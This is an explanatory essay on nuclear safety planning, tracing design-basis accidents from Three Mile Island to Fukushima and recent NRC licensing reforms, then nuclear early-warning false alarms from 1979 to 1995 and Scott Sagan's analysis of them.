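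This method is deterministic, which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) defines as assessing safety without considering how probable an event is. Its advantages are that a company knows what it has to build, a regulator can check the calculation, and pessimistic assumptions leave some margin for surprises. But probability still affects which accidents go on the list. In a passage quoted by Power Magazine, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes beyond-design-basis events as possible accidents that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely.

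### Why the largest pipe became the reference case

In the type of reactor at Three Mile Island, pumps push water through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at around 300°C. If a main pipe broke in two, much of the water would flash into steam and the reactor would empty in about half a minute.

American regulators at first relied on the containment, a thick concrete building around the reactor, to hold in whatever escaped. By the mid-1960s companies were ordering reactors so large that a melted core might break through it, so regulators needed to be confident that the core would not melt. They used a break in the largest pipe as the main test because it would drain the reactor fastest and put great pressure on the containment. They reasoned that pumps and walls able to cope with that break could cope with anything smaller.

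Basing safety limits on a large break then drew more attention to that accident. Small-scale experiments around 1970 raised doubts about whether emergency water would reach the core after such a break, and critics challenged the cooling systems at public hearings in 1972 and 1973. Experts on both sides spent years on this one accident.

Their reasoning was sound for the volume of water but not for pressure or time. After a large break, the pressure collapses, and storage tanks and big low-pressure pumps can add water automatically before operators have time to act. Water leaves more slowly through a small hole, so the pressure stays too high for the big pumps, and cooling depends on smaller high-pressure ones. Less heat escapes through the hole as well, so the plant's steam generators have to remove the rest. The accident also lasts for hours, which gives operators time to misread it and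 switch off equipment that should stay on.

### The stuck valve at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam, and the reactor shut down. All this was normal. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. This left a small hole at the top of the pressuriser, a tank that steadies the reactor's pressure with a cushion of steam above the water.

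The valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the controls had sent an electrical signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

The high-pressure pumps started automatically, as designed. The operators saw the water level in the pressuriser rising. They had learned never to let the tank fill completely, which they called "going solid", because without the steam cushion a small change in temperature could cause a damaging jump in pressure. A high level normally meant the reactor had too much water, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. But with steam escaping from the top of the tank, the pressure had dropped so far that water was boiling in the core, and the bubbles pushed more water up into the pressuriser. The pressuriser level rose while the reactor was losing water, and no instrument measured the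 level in the core.

More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind. Nobody closed the block valve, a second valve that could shut off the leak, for over two hours. By then steam was overheating the upper part of the core.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. In its October 1979 *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the commission judged that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck, if the operators had left the pumps alone. The NRC's own investigators argued that there would have been no accident if the operators had followed their written procedure for a loss of coolant. But as the commission pointed out, the operators did not know that they were losing coolant, so they did not think the procedure applied. American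 plants later rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as temperature and pressure, without first identifying the accident.

Some of the preparation for a large pipe break did help. The containment building was designed to withstand a burst main pipe, and it held when hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside and raised the pressure by 28 pounds per square inch. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while about 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's cooling circuit.

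### Had regulators neglected small breaks?

The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC had concentrated on large leaks and paid too little attention to leaks of this size. During licensing, for example, the company and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would not be significant for weeks after a large break. At Three Mile Island, hydrogen built up to a flammable level within ten hours.

The classification of equipment had a similar gap. The relief valve was not classified as "safety-related" because the block valve could close off the leak if the relief valve stuck open, and the block valve was not classified that way because the relief valve in front of it would normally be closed. As early as 1975, the NRC had considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents. An industry association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, opposed the requirement partly because the instruments would cover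 accidents beyond the design basis.

Regulators had received specific warnings too. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. The incident did little harm because the reactor was at 9% power and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote that at full power the core would quite possibly have been uncovered. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised the same problem. An NRC inspector spent five months trying to interest colleagues in it, then took it to two of the commissioners a week before the accident. When the accident happened, nobody had given the operators clear instructions.

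Pigford, a member of the commission, generally agreed with its conclusions but objected to this part. He wrote that engineers had already analysed and predicted small-break accidents. He also thought the hydrogen finding was misleading, because an analysis of any break, large or small, will predict a lot of hydrogen if someone cuts the emergency water as far as the operators did. In his view the safety equipment had worked, and the analysts had wrongly overlooked poor training and the operators' ability to defeat the equipment.

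These positions are compatible. American rules did require companies to analyse a range of break sizes, which supports Pigford. But that analysis did not help the operators, because their training and instructions did not yet reflect it. Pigford's point about hydrogen also suggests a weakness in the method, since the licensing calculation allowed for the failure of one machine but did not account for a well-meaning crew turning down several working ones.

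### How probabilistic assessment differs

One of the analyses Pigford had in mind was the Reactor Safety Study, known by its report number, WASH-1400. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, commissioned it from a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team circulated a draft in 1974, and the NRC published the final version in October 1975.

Rasmussen's team estimated how often each accident would happen, instead of asking whether a plant could survive each accident on a list. They began with an event such as a broken pipe and asked in turn whether each safety system would work, following both answers until the core was either safe or damaged. This produces a branching diagram called an event tree. To estimate how often a system would fail, they worked backwards from its failure to the faults in valves, pumps and wires and the human mistakes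 that could cause it.

The team's middle estimates were one large pipe break in 10,000 years of operating one reactor, and one small break in 1,000. If emergency cooling failed once in every 100 times it was needed after either kind of break, large breaks would damage a core once in a million reactor-years, and small breaks once in 100,000. Small breaks are therefore the greater danger, because they happen ten times as often and can also damage the core.

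By 1979 American plants had operated for more than 400 reactor-years. At the study's estimated rates, the chance of at least one large break in that time was about 4%, and of at least one small break about 33%. Counting stuck valves, which have the same effect as small breaks, raises the second figure. The Kemeny Commission concluded from the study that an accident like the one at Three Mile Island should have been expected by then, and criticised the NRC for not using the study systematically in its reviews.

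The NRC had some reason for caution. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers. In January 1979, two months before the accident, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The criticism was fair, but the study's finding that small breaks were more likely than large ones did not depend on precise figures.

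A probabilistic assessment still depends on someone's choice of which starting events to include. It can show which of those events matter most, and the NRC used such assessments to extend its requirements after 1979. One new rule, issued in 1988, covered station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant. It required companies to show that they could keep the core cool for a set time, typically four or eight hours, until power was restored.

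### Fukushima's flood

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The three running reactors shut down, and the diesel generators started. The first tsunami wave arrived about 45 minutes later. According to the IAEA's *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011), the plant's defences could withstand waves up to 5.7 metres high. The largest waves were 14 to 15 metres high, and the ground around the first four reactors was only 10 metres above the sea.

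Water came in through doors and ventilation openings and flooded generators, batteries and the switchgear that distributes power. It also wrecked the seawater pumps that carried away heat. One air-cooled generator kept running and supplied Units 5 and 6. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost even the battery power for their instruments. Fuel melted in the three reactors that had been running, hydrogen explosions damaged three buildings, and more than 140,000 people had to leave their homes.

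At Unit 1, a safety feature meant for a different accident may have made things worse. The reactor had a condenser that could cool it without pumps. The condenser's valves were designed to close if a steam pipe broke, and a loss of battery power produced the same signal as a broken pipe. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded after Three Mile Island, describes the resulting confusion in *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident* (2012). For several hours, staff in the emergency centre believed the condenser was working and gave priority to Unit 2, although Unit 1 was in greater danger and its fuel was probably already exposed.

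The IAEA team used the term "cliff-edge effects" for the way the plant failed. A flood that stays below a plant's doorways may do little damage, but one slightly higher can disable most of the equipment inside. Japanese planners had not prepared for the consequences of such a flood. In the foreword to the IAEA's 2015 report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the agency's director-general, Yukiya Amano, wrote that they had assumed a plant would never lose all its power for more than a short time, and had not considered a crisis at several reactors at once.

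### Backups that fail together

Designers protect a plant by installing more than one of each important machine. If a generator fails to start once in 100 demands, two generators should both fail once in 10,000 demands (1/100 × 1/100), and three should fail together once in a million. These figures are correct only if the failures are independent.

If one in 1,000 demands comes with a flood that disables every generator, the plant will lose all its generators about once in 1,000 demands, a thousand times as often as the calculation for three generators suggested. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding a fourth or a tenth generator in the same basement would make almost no difference. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off the grid, which made the generators necessary, and also caused the tsunami that flooded them.

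Besides floods, a bad batch of fuel or a mistake in a maintenance manual can disable identical machines together. Analysts often allow for this by estimating what share of a machine's failures will affect all its copies. If the share is 5%, three generators that each fail once in 100 demands will all fail together about once in 2,000 (1/100 × 5/100). Backups are less likely to fail together if they differ from one another and are kept apart, for instance if some are cooled by air and others by water, and one sits on a hill. Fukushima had partly done this with three air-cooled generators, but the water disabled two of them by flooding their switchgear.

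### Why Onagawa survived

The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres up the coast, was closer to the centre of the earthquake. The wave there reached about 13 metres. The site stood at 14.8 metres before the earthquake, which lowered the land by a metre, leaving the main buildings about 80 centimetres above the water. All three reactors shut down safely, and several hundred local people who had lost their homes sheltered at the plant.

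When Tohoku Electric planned its first reactor at Onagawa, records suggested a tsunami of about 3 metres, close to the 3.1 metres that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) assumed at Fukushima. But Yanosuke Hirai, a retired executive on Tohoku Electric's planning committee, pressed for a much higher site, partly because of accounts of a great tsunami in the year 869. TEPCO, by contrast, had cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres to reach firmer rock and reduce the cost of pumping seawater.

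Onagawa is good evidence that building higher could have saved Fukushima Daiichi, but weaker evidence that Tohoku Electric had a better method, since a wave one metre higher would have reached the Onagawa site. Onagawa also kept one of its five power lines. Even so, seawater entered a basement through an intake and disabled the cooling for two generators.

Fukushima Daini, a TEPCO plant about 10 kilometres south of Daiichi, stood lower than Onagawa, and waves higher than its design level of 5.2 metres flooded it. It did not lose all power as Daiichi did, because one outside line survived, and its control room instruments kept working. TEPCO sent in replacement pump motors by helicopter and truck, and about 200 workers laid 9 kilometres of temporary cable. They brought all four reactors to cold shutdown by 15 March.

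### Estimates that TEPCO did not act on

TEPCO reviewed its tsunami assumption for Daiichi at least five times, according to INPO. By 2008 its engineers had calculated waves as high as those that hit the plant in 2011.

| Date | Height above sea level | Basis | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original licence | 3.1 m | The 1960 tsunami from Chile, the highest recorded on that coast | Designed the plant for it |
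| 2002 | 5.7 m | A method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | Raised the seawater pumps |
| 2008 | 9 m | A study of the tsunami of 869 | Looked for traces of old tsunamis and asked the society to review the study's model |
| 2008 | 15.7 m | A government body's statement that a great earthquake could occur anywhere along the offshore trench | Asked the society for a review and formed a working group in 2010 |
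| 2009 | 6.1 m | An update to the society's method | Raised the pumps again |

TEPCO's managers doubted the highest tsunami estimate because it was based on a hypothetical earthquake. The government body had not said where off Fukushima such an earthquake would start, so engineers used the characteristics of one that had struck further north in 1896. TEPCO drilled at five places on the coast and found no sign of a past tsunami above 4 metres. National and local disaster planners had not used the government body's statement in their calculations either.

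These were reasons to doubt that a 15.7-metre wave would come, but they did not justify leaving the plant unprotected while experts studied the question. Managers knew that such a wave would disable the seawater pumps. INPO found that, when deciding whether to act, they had not considered that the buildings could flood and the plant could lose all power, and that nobody had walked through the plant to see what the water would reach. The working group was still concentrating on the pumps in March 2011. Watertight doors, or a spare generator on higher ground, would have been useful whether the wave was 9 metres high or 15.

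INPO carried out its review at TEPCO's request and did not examine the regulator's role. Other assessments were harsher. According to an account reposted by ICSF, which supports fishing communities, the IAEA's full 2015 report criticised TEPCO for taking no interim measures and the Japanese regulator for not requiring prompt action. The Business Standard's *Japan under-estimated Fukushima tsunami risk* reported that the IAEA also found weaknesses at the plant that a full probabilistic assessment had never examined. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Japanese parliament's investigation, called the accident "profoundly manmade".

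Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO's executives should have acted. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen for failing to act. A higher court reversed this in 2025, finding that they could not have been expected to foresee the tsunami. Legal liability depends on how credible the warning was, but planners can also consider how much a mistake would cost. The government's estimate of the accident's cost has reached about 23.4 trillion yen. If the chance of such a flood was one in 1,000 a year, as the gap between the tsunamis of 869 and 2011 roughly suggests, it would have been worth spending up to 23 billion yen a year on a measure certain to prevent the accident.

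### Portable equipment and stress tests

After Fukushima, many regulators considered what a plant would do if its defences failed, as well as how to strengthen defences such as sea walls. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare to keep their fuel cool indefinitely without their permanently installed alternating-current power. Under the industry's response, called FLEX, operators first use the plant's own batteries and steam-driven pumps, then connect portable pumps and generators stored on site, and finally bring in more from two national depots, in Tennessee and Arizona.

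FLEX is an example of capability-based planning because its portable pumps work the same way after a flood, an earthquake or a storm. Fukushima's staff tried something similar with fire engines, but debris covered the connection points and nobody had added them to the plant's drawings. Under FLEX, crews know where the connections are and practise using them.

FLEX still relies on a planning scenario, and the industry's basic case assumes that batteries and internal wiring survive, which they did not at several of Fukushima's reactors. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), which turned the order into a permanent rule, requires plants to protect the stored equipment only against natural hazards as severe as those in the original design basis. An earlier draft would have required protection against newly estimated floods and earthquakes, some of which were worse. The commissioners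 approved the final version by three votes to two, Power Magazine reported, and left the new estimates to case-by-case review. At a plant with an outdated flood estimate, the same flood could therefore reach both the permanent and portable generators.

European governments began with "stress tests" in 2011 and 2012. Operators calculated how far an earthquake or flood could exceed the design basis before the plant's safety would deteriorate sharply. They then assumed that the plant had lost its power and cooling water, regardless of how likely this was, and worked out how much time staff would have to respond. Regulators from other countries checked the results. France then required a "hardened core" of equipment for extreme events at every plant, and its national power company formed a rapid-response team that can bring pumps and generators to any of its sites.

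The European Commission estimated in 2012 that these upgrades would cost between €30 million and €200 million for each reactor, or €10 billion to €25 billion across the European Union. American companies spent about $4 billion, roughly $40 million a reactor. Critics in the industry doubted that every measure was worth its price. In 2013 the NRC's commissioners agreed with them on one of the largest, declining to require filters on the emergency vents of 31 reactors similar to those at Fukushima. The agency's staff had wanted the filters, though their own figures did not show that the benefits would exceed the cost. Environmental groups thought the European tests were too lenient because they largely left out terrorist attacks and aircraft crashes.

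The dispute over cost depends on how likely an accident is and how much damage it would do. As a rough calculation, suppose a reactor has a one in 50,000 chance each year of an accident as costly as Fukushima, about $160 billion, and that the new equipment halves it. The expected saving is $1.6 million a year, which would recover the equipment's $40 million cost in 25 years. If the original chance was one in 500,000, that would take 250 years, far longer than any reactor will run. Estimates for rare floods and earthquakes can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so reasonable people can disagree about the same upgrade. Many accidents would also cost much less than Fukushima. The Kemeny Commission's consultants put the bill for Three Mile Island at between $1 billion and $1.9 billion if the owner could repair the plant.

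### American licensing in 2025 and 2026

The United States is changing how it decides which accidents fall within a reactor's design basis. New licensing rules, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, the rules are optional and suit a wider range of designs than the older ones, which regulators wrote for large water-cooled reactors.

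Under the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), applicants consider sequences of events, including what operators do right or wrong, and sort them by likelihood. "Anticipated" sequences are expected to happen at least once in a plant's life. "Unlikely" and "very unlikely" ones are not, but applicants must still consider them. This brings accidents like Three Mile Island more clearly into the licensing process. The NRC has also kept design-basis accidents, which applicants analyse deterministically, and a design-basis level for each external hazard. If a company chooses too low a flood level under Part 53, a flood slightly above that level could therefore still cause a sudden, severe failure.

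The NRC is also revising the older rules. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered it to adopt thresholds focusing safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". It responded in July 2026 with a proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would for the first time add general definitions of design-basis and beyond-design-basis events to those rules. The dividing line would depend mainly on how often the starting event is likely to occur.

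NRC staff described three levels of treatment at a public meeting in August. Companies would analyse the most frequent events with the traditional pessimistic methods. For rarer events, they could use realistic assumptions and count on all equipment the event had not disabled, provided they examined the main uncertainties and any cliff-edge effects. The rarest events would receive no regulatory treatment unless another rule required it. Existing requirements for station blackouts would remain. The NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026. The rule would apply to new applications after a transition period, and existing plants could choose to adopt it.

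Sorting events by frequency would have helped before Three Mile Island by putting small breaks ahead of large ones. Requiring companies to look for cliff edges addresses a central weakness at Fukushima. Engineers also have limited time, and studying an almost impossible accident leaves them less of it for likelier ones.

The danger lies at the lower threshold, because the frequency of very rare events is hard to know. Engineers can estimate how often valves stick because plants have thousands of valves and decades of records, but one stretch of coast may have only one or two recorded great tsunamis in a thousand years. TEPCO's managers doubted the 15.7-metre estimate partly because of this lack of data. Under the proposed system, an applicant with similar doubts could place such a wave in the lowest category, where nobody would have to look for the cliff edge.

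Related NRC proposals would match protection to the harm that a failure could cause. Draft guidance would require equipment to withstand rarer events, including floods, if its failure would have worse consequences. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that a separate proposal in September 2026 would apply a graded approach to earthquakes. This could direct money to the most important machines, but engineers would have to judge the importance of groups of machines as well as of each one. At Fukushima, for example, the loss of a single generator would have mattered little, and the plant's designers had planned for it.

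## Warning systems tuned to detect attack: nuclear false alarms

While reactor regulators worked from a list of accidents, the officers who designed nuclear warning systems concentrated on one event, a deliberate surprise missile attack. They built radars, satellites and procedures to detect it within minutes. No such attack has come, but test data, a faulty chip, sunlight and a research rocket have all triggered warnings that crews had to judge.

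### Minutes to decide

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. American planners feared that the first warheads would destroy bombers, missile silos and command posts before a president could order retaliation. In the early 1960s, American radars gave about 15 minutes' warning. Satellites that detected the heat of missile engines later raised this to between 25 and 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, believed the president would have only three to seven of those minutes to decide.

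Early-warning systems gave presidents the option of launch on warning, firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead lands. Supporters argue that an enemy has less reason to attack missile silos if they may be empty when its warheads arrive. But a president who launches on warning has only data to act on, without the proof that an explosion would provide. According to the Arms Control Association, the American and Russian presidents can both still launch on warning.

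*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the American system after a series of false alarms, explains how it worked. Satellites would detect a launch first, and radars would pick up the missiles minutes later. Designers used both because satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so the same stray signal is unlikely to fool both. Most data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and to command posts at the Pentagon and in Maryland. Some sensors also sent data directly to those posts.

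Officers assessed a warning in up to three conference calls. In the first, the missile display conference, duty officers reviewed the data. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third, the missile attack conference, would have brought in the president.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
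|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The numbers at the top are large because the designers chose to accept extra alarms and rely on officers to reject them. The satellites compared each hot spot with the heat of known Soviet missiles, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. Engineers can reduce false alarms by setting a sensor to ignore doubtful signals, but the same sensor is then more likely to miss a missile. A better sensor can reduce both errors.

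SAC also took reversible steps early. At the first sign of attack, bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, because aircraft on the ground would be easy to destroy. They could switch the engines off if the alarm was false, whereas nobody can recall a missile after launch.

### How much an alarm proves

Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, a false alarm comes once a year, and a sensor detects 99% of real attacks. In 1,000 years, the sensor will give on average about 1,000 false alarms and 0.99 true ones, so the chance that any one alarm is true is about 0.1%. Nearly all the alarms are false, even though the sensor rarely misses an attack, because attacks are much rarer than errors. The same would be true of alerts about rare AI incidents.

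A second, independent sensor with the same error rate would give a false alarm on the same day as about 2.74 (1,000/365) of the first sensor's 1,000 false alarms. The probability that both sensors detect a real attack is 0.98 (0.99 × 0.99). If both sound on the same day, the chance of an attack is therefore 0.98/(0.98 + 2.74), or about 26%. If officers count only alarms that occur within the same ten minutes, coinciding false alarms become very rare and the chance rises to about 98%.

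Shared faults undo most of this gain. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms comes from something that also sets off the second, such as an error in software they share, both will give a false alarm together about 100 times in 1,000 years. A double alarm will then imply only a 1% chance of attack. Reactor designers made the same mistake when they put several backup generators where one flood could reach them all.

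A crisis raises the starting odds of an attack. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 1,000, which is 365 times the peacetime rate, a single alarm implies a 27% chance of attack and two independent alarms imply 99%. Officers would be right to take the same warning more seriously in a crisis, but they would also be more likely to mistake a fault that affected both sensors for an attack.

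Nobody knows how likely an attack was, and the number of false alarms depends on what counts as one. In March 1978, Brzezinski told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978) that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had believed none of them. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats in the eighteen months to June 1980.

### Test data on live screens, November 1979

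On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon generated a "high confidence" report of a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, joined the conference call at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), written that day, he recalled wondering how to use the four or five minutes left. The rules technically required the Pentagon's duty officer to bring in Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but the officer held off because no second radar had confirmed the track. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

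Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The data came from software that NORAD was using to simulate a Soviet attack and test its computers. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board.

This time officers recognised the error because they could see that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) that officers had noticed inconsistencies within a minute and dismissed the threat in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment eight minutes after the test data appeared.

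The cause remains disputed. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* give similar accounts. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because nobody explained how the simulation reached the live display and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Brown's memo did not satisfy the White House. According to source notes in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, Brzezinski's deputy called it an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball", and Carter wrote that he should have heard about the alarm immediately.

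A well-known story about the false alarm of 9 November may instead describe one from the following June. Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive dates this to 9 November, but that day's alarm came in mid-morning in Washington. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and produced similar missile counts, so it fits the story better.

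Brown told Carter that a new rule against connecting the test computer without warning had eliminated the chance of a repeat. NORAD also built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). But on 5 March 1980, before the centre opened, another simulation led NORAD to convene a missile display conference. During tests at a radar site not yet in service, the system had mistaken a simulated target for a real one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) records that staff had followed the procedures for simulations exactly.

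### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD continually sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a chip in a communications device began changing some of the zeros to twos. SAC's screen showed two missiles from submarines, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines.

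NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and looked normal, so staff there could not see what they were sending to everyone else. Officers rejected the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) shows that it took 32 minutes to end the conference. But such a conference also triggered the Pacific Command's emergency aircraft to prepare for take-off. According to Hart and Goldwater, the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

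On 6 June, NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. Engineers had added a program to catch the error, but it did not work, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, though Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. GAO also blamed the lack of software checks on outgoing messages, which is the more useful explanation because any chip can fail.

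NORAD changed the format of its line-check message and installed a screen that showed what it was sending. Command posts kept a secure telephone line open so that officers could quickly correct a false display, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated. SAC's duty officer had previously alerted the bombers on any sign of attack, but now usually had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before alerting them. This made a needless alert less likely but could delay the bombers slightly in a real attack. GAO reported in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

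False alarms could also lead officers to miss a real attack. Brown worried that people might ignore a true warning after so many false ones. Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews busy tracing stray data could have dealt with an attack that followed.

### Five missiles, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September and NATO was preparing a nuclear exercise. The warning came from satellites added to the command system only that year. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked the satellite data, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

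In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think sunlight caused the false alarm. Soviet designers had the satellites view American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana could line up, and high clouds would then reflect sunlight like mirrors. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it fits what the Soviet Union apparently did the following year, when it began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle.

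Petrov took the warning of five missiles for an error mainly because he expected any American attack to be massive, as the planning scenario assumed. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He was right, but expecting a massive attack could have misled him if an American crew had launched a few missiles by mistake or if the United States had tried a small strike on Soviet leaders.

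Pavel Podvig, one of the three researchers who proposed the sunlight explanation, disputes the common view that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He argues on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so its leaders would have waited for explosions on Soviet soil. At least three higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm. Without explosions, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary order to make the forces ready.

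Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. His argument is a good reason to doubt that Petrov's decision was all that kept the satellite alarm from leading to a launch. It is weaker evidence of what frightened leaders would have done, because they could have departed from their plans.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews saw a large rocket rise off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights, but on radar it resembled a submarine-launched missile, perhaps one intended to blind Russia's defences before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. They tracked the rocket for several minutes until they could tell it was not heading for Russia.

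Russian President Boris Yeltsin said that the launch had led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, according to the Arms Control Association. If so, the alarm was serious, but how close Russia came to launching nuclear weapons is disputed. Much of the argument that the incident was dangerous depends on Yeltsin's own account, and relations with the United States were far better than in 1983.

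### Scott Sagan and the case that the checks worked

None of these alarms led to a launch. Brown concluded after the November 1979 alarm that the warning system was fundamentally sound, because people had overridden a computer's mistake. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June 1980 alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. But the State Department adviser Marshall Shulman, writing about false alarms in 1979, described a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

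Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed that criticism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He used the record of nuclear weapons to compare two theories about dangerous technology. High reliability theorists believe that an organisation can avoid serious accidents if its leaders put safety first, install backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accident" theory predicts that accidents will eventually happen in any system whose parts interact in unexpected ways and whose failures spread quickly. Sagan had expected the nuclear record to favour high reliability theory, but he found so many near misses that he decided Perrow's theory explained the record better.

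On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey falsely reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Officers learned that the warning was false when the predicted explosion did not occur. NORAD again mistook test data for a real attack in 1979, which supports Sagan's claim that military organisations are slow to learn from near misses.

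Sagan also argued that backups can cause accidents. The false warning of June 1980 is a good example, because it travelled in a message sent to check that the lines worked. But the direct sensor feeds were also backups, and they exposed the error because they did not pass through the faulty device.

Sagan's argument about timing is harder to answer. He pointed out that officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was quite possible. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that NORAD held a threat assessment conference for five minutes, until it was clear that the missiles had landed in Soviet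 territory. If the chip had failed during those minutes, the sensors would have shown real missiles in flight.

The checks therefore worked, but under fairly easy conditions, because the American sensors were functioning and neither alarm came during a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. The long record without an accidental launch is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the chance of an accidental launch had been 4.4% every year since 1960, there would be a 5% chance of reaching 2026 without one.

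### Hotlines, agreements and locks

Nuclear planners had considered accidents. During the Cuban crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link. In September 1971 they signed an agreement to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify each other of unexplained nuclear incidents or unidentified objects on their warning systems if these could create a risk of war. In 1976 they added a protocol on emergency messages, which may have remained secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

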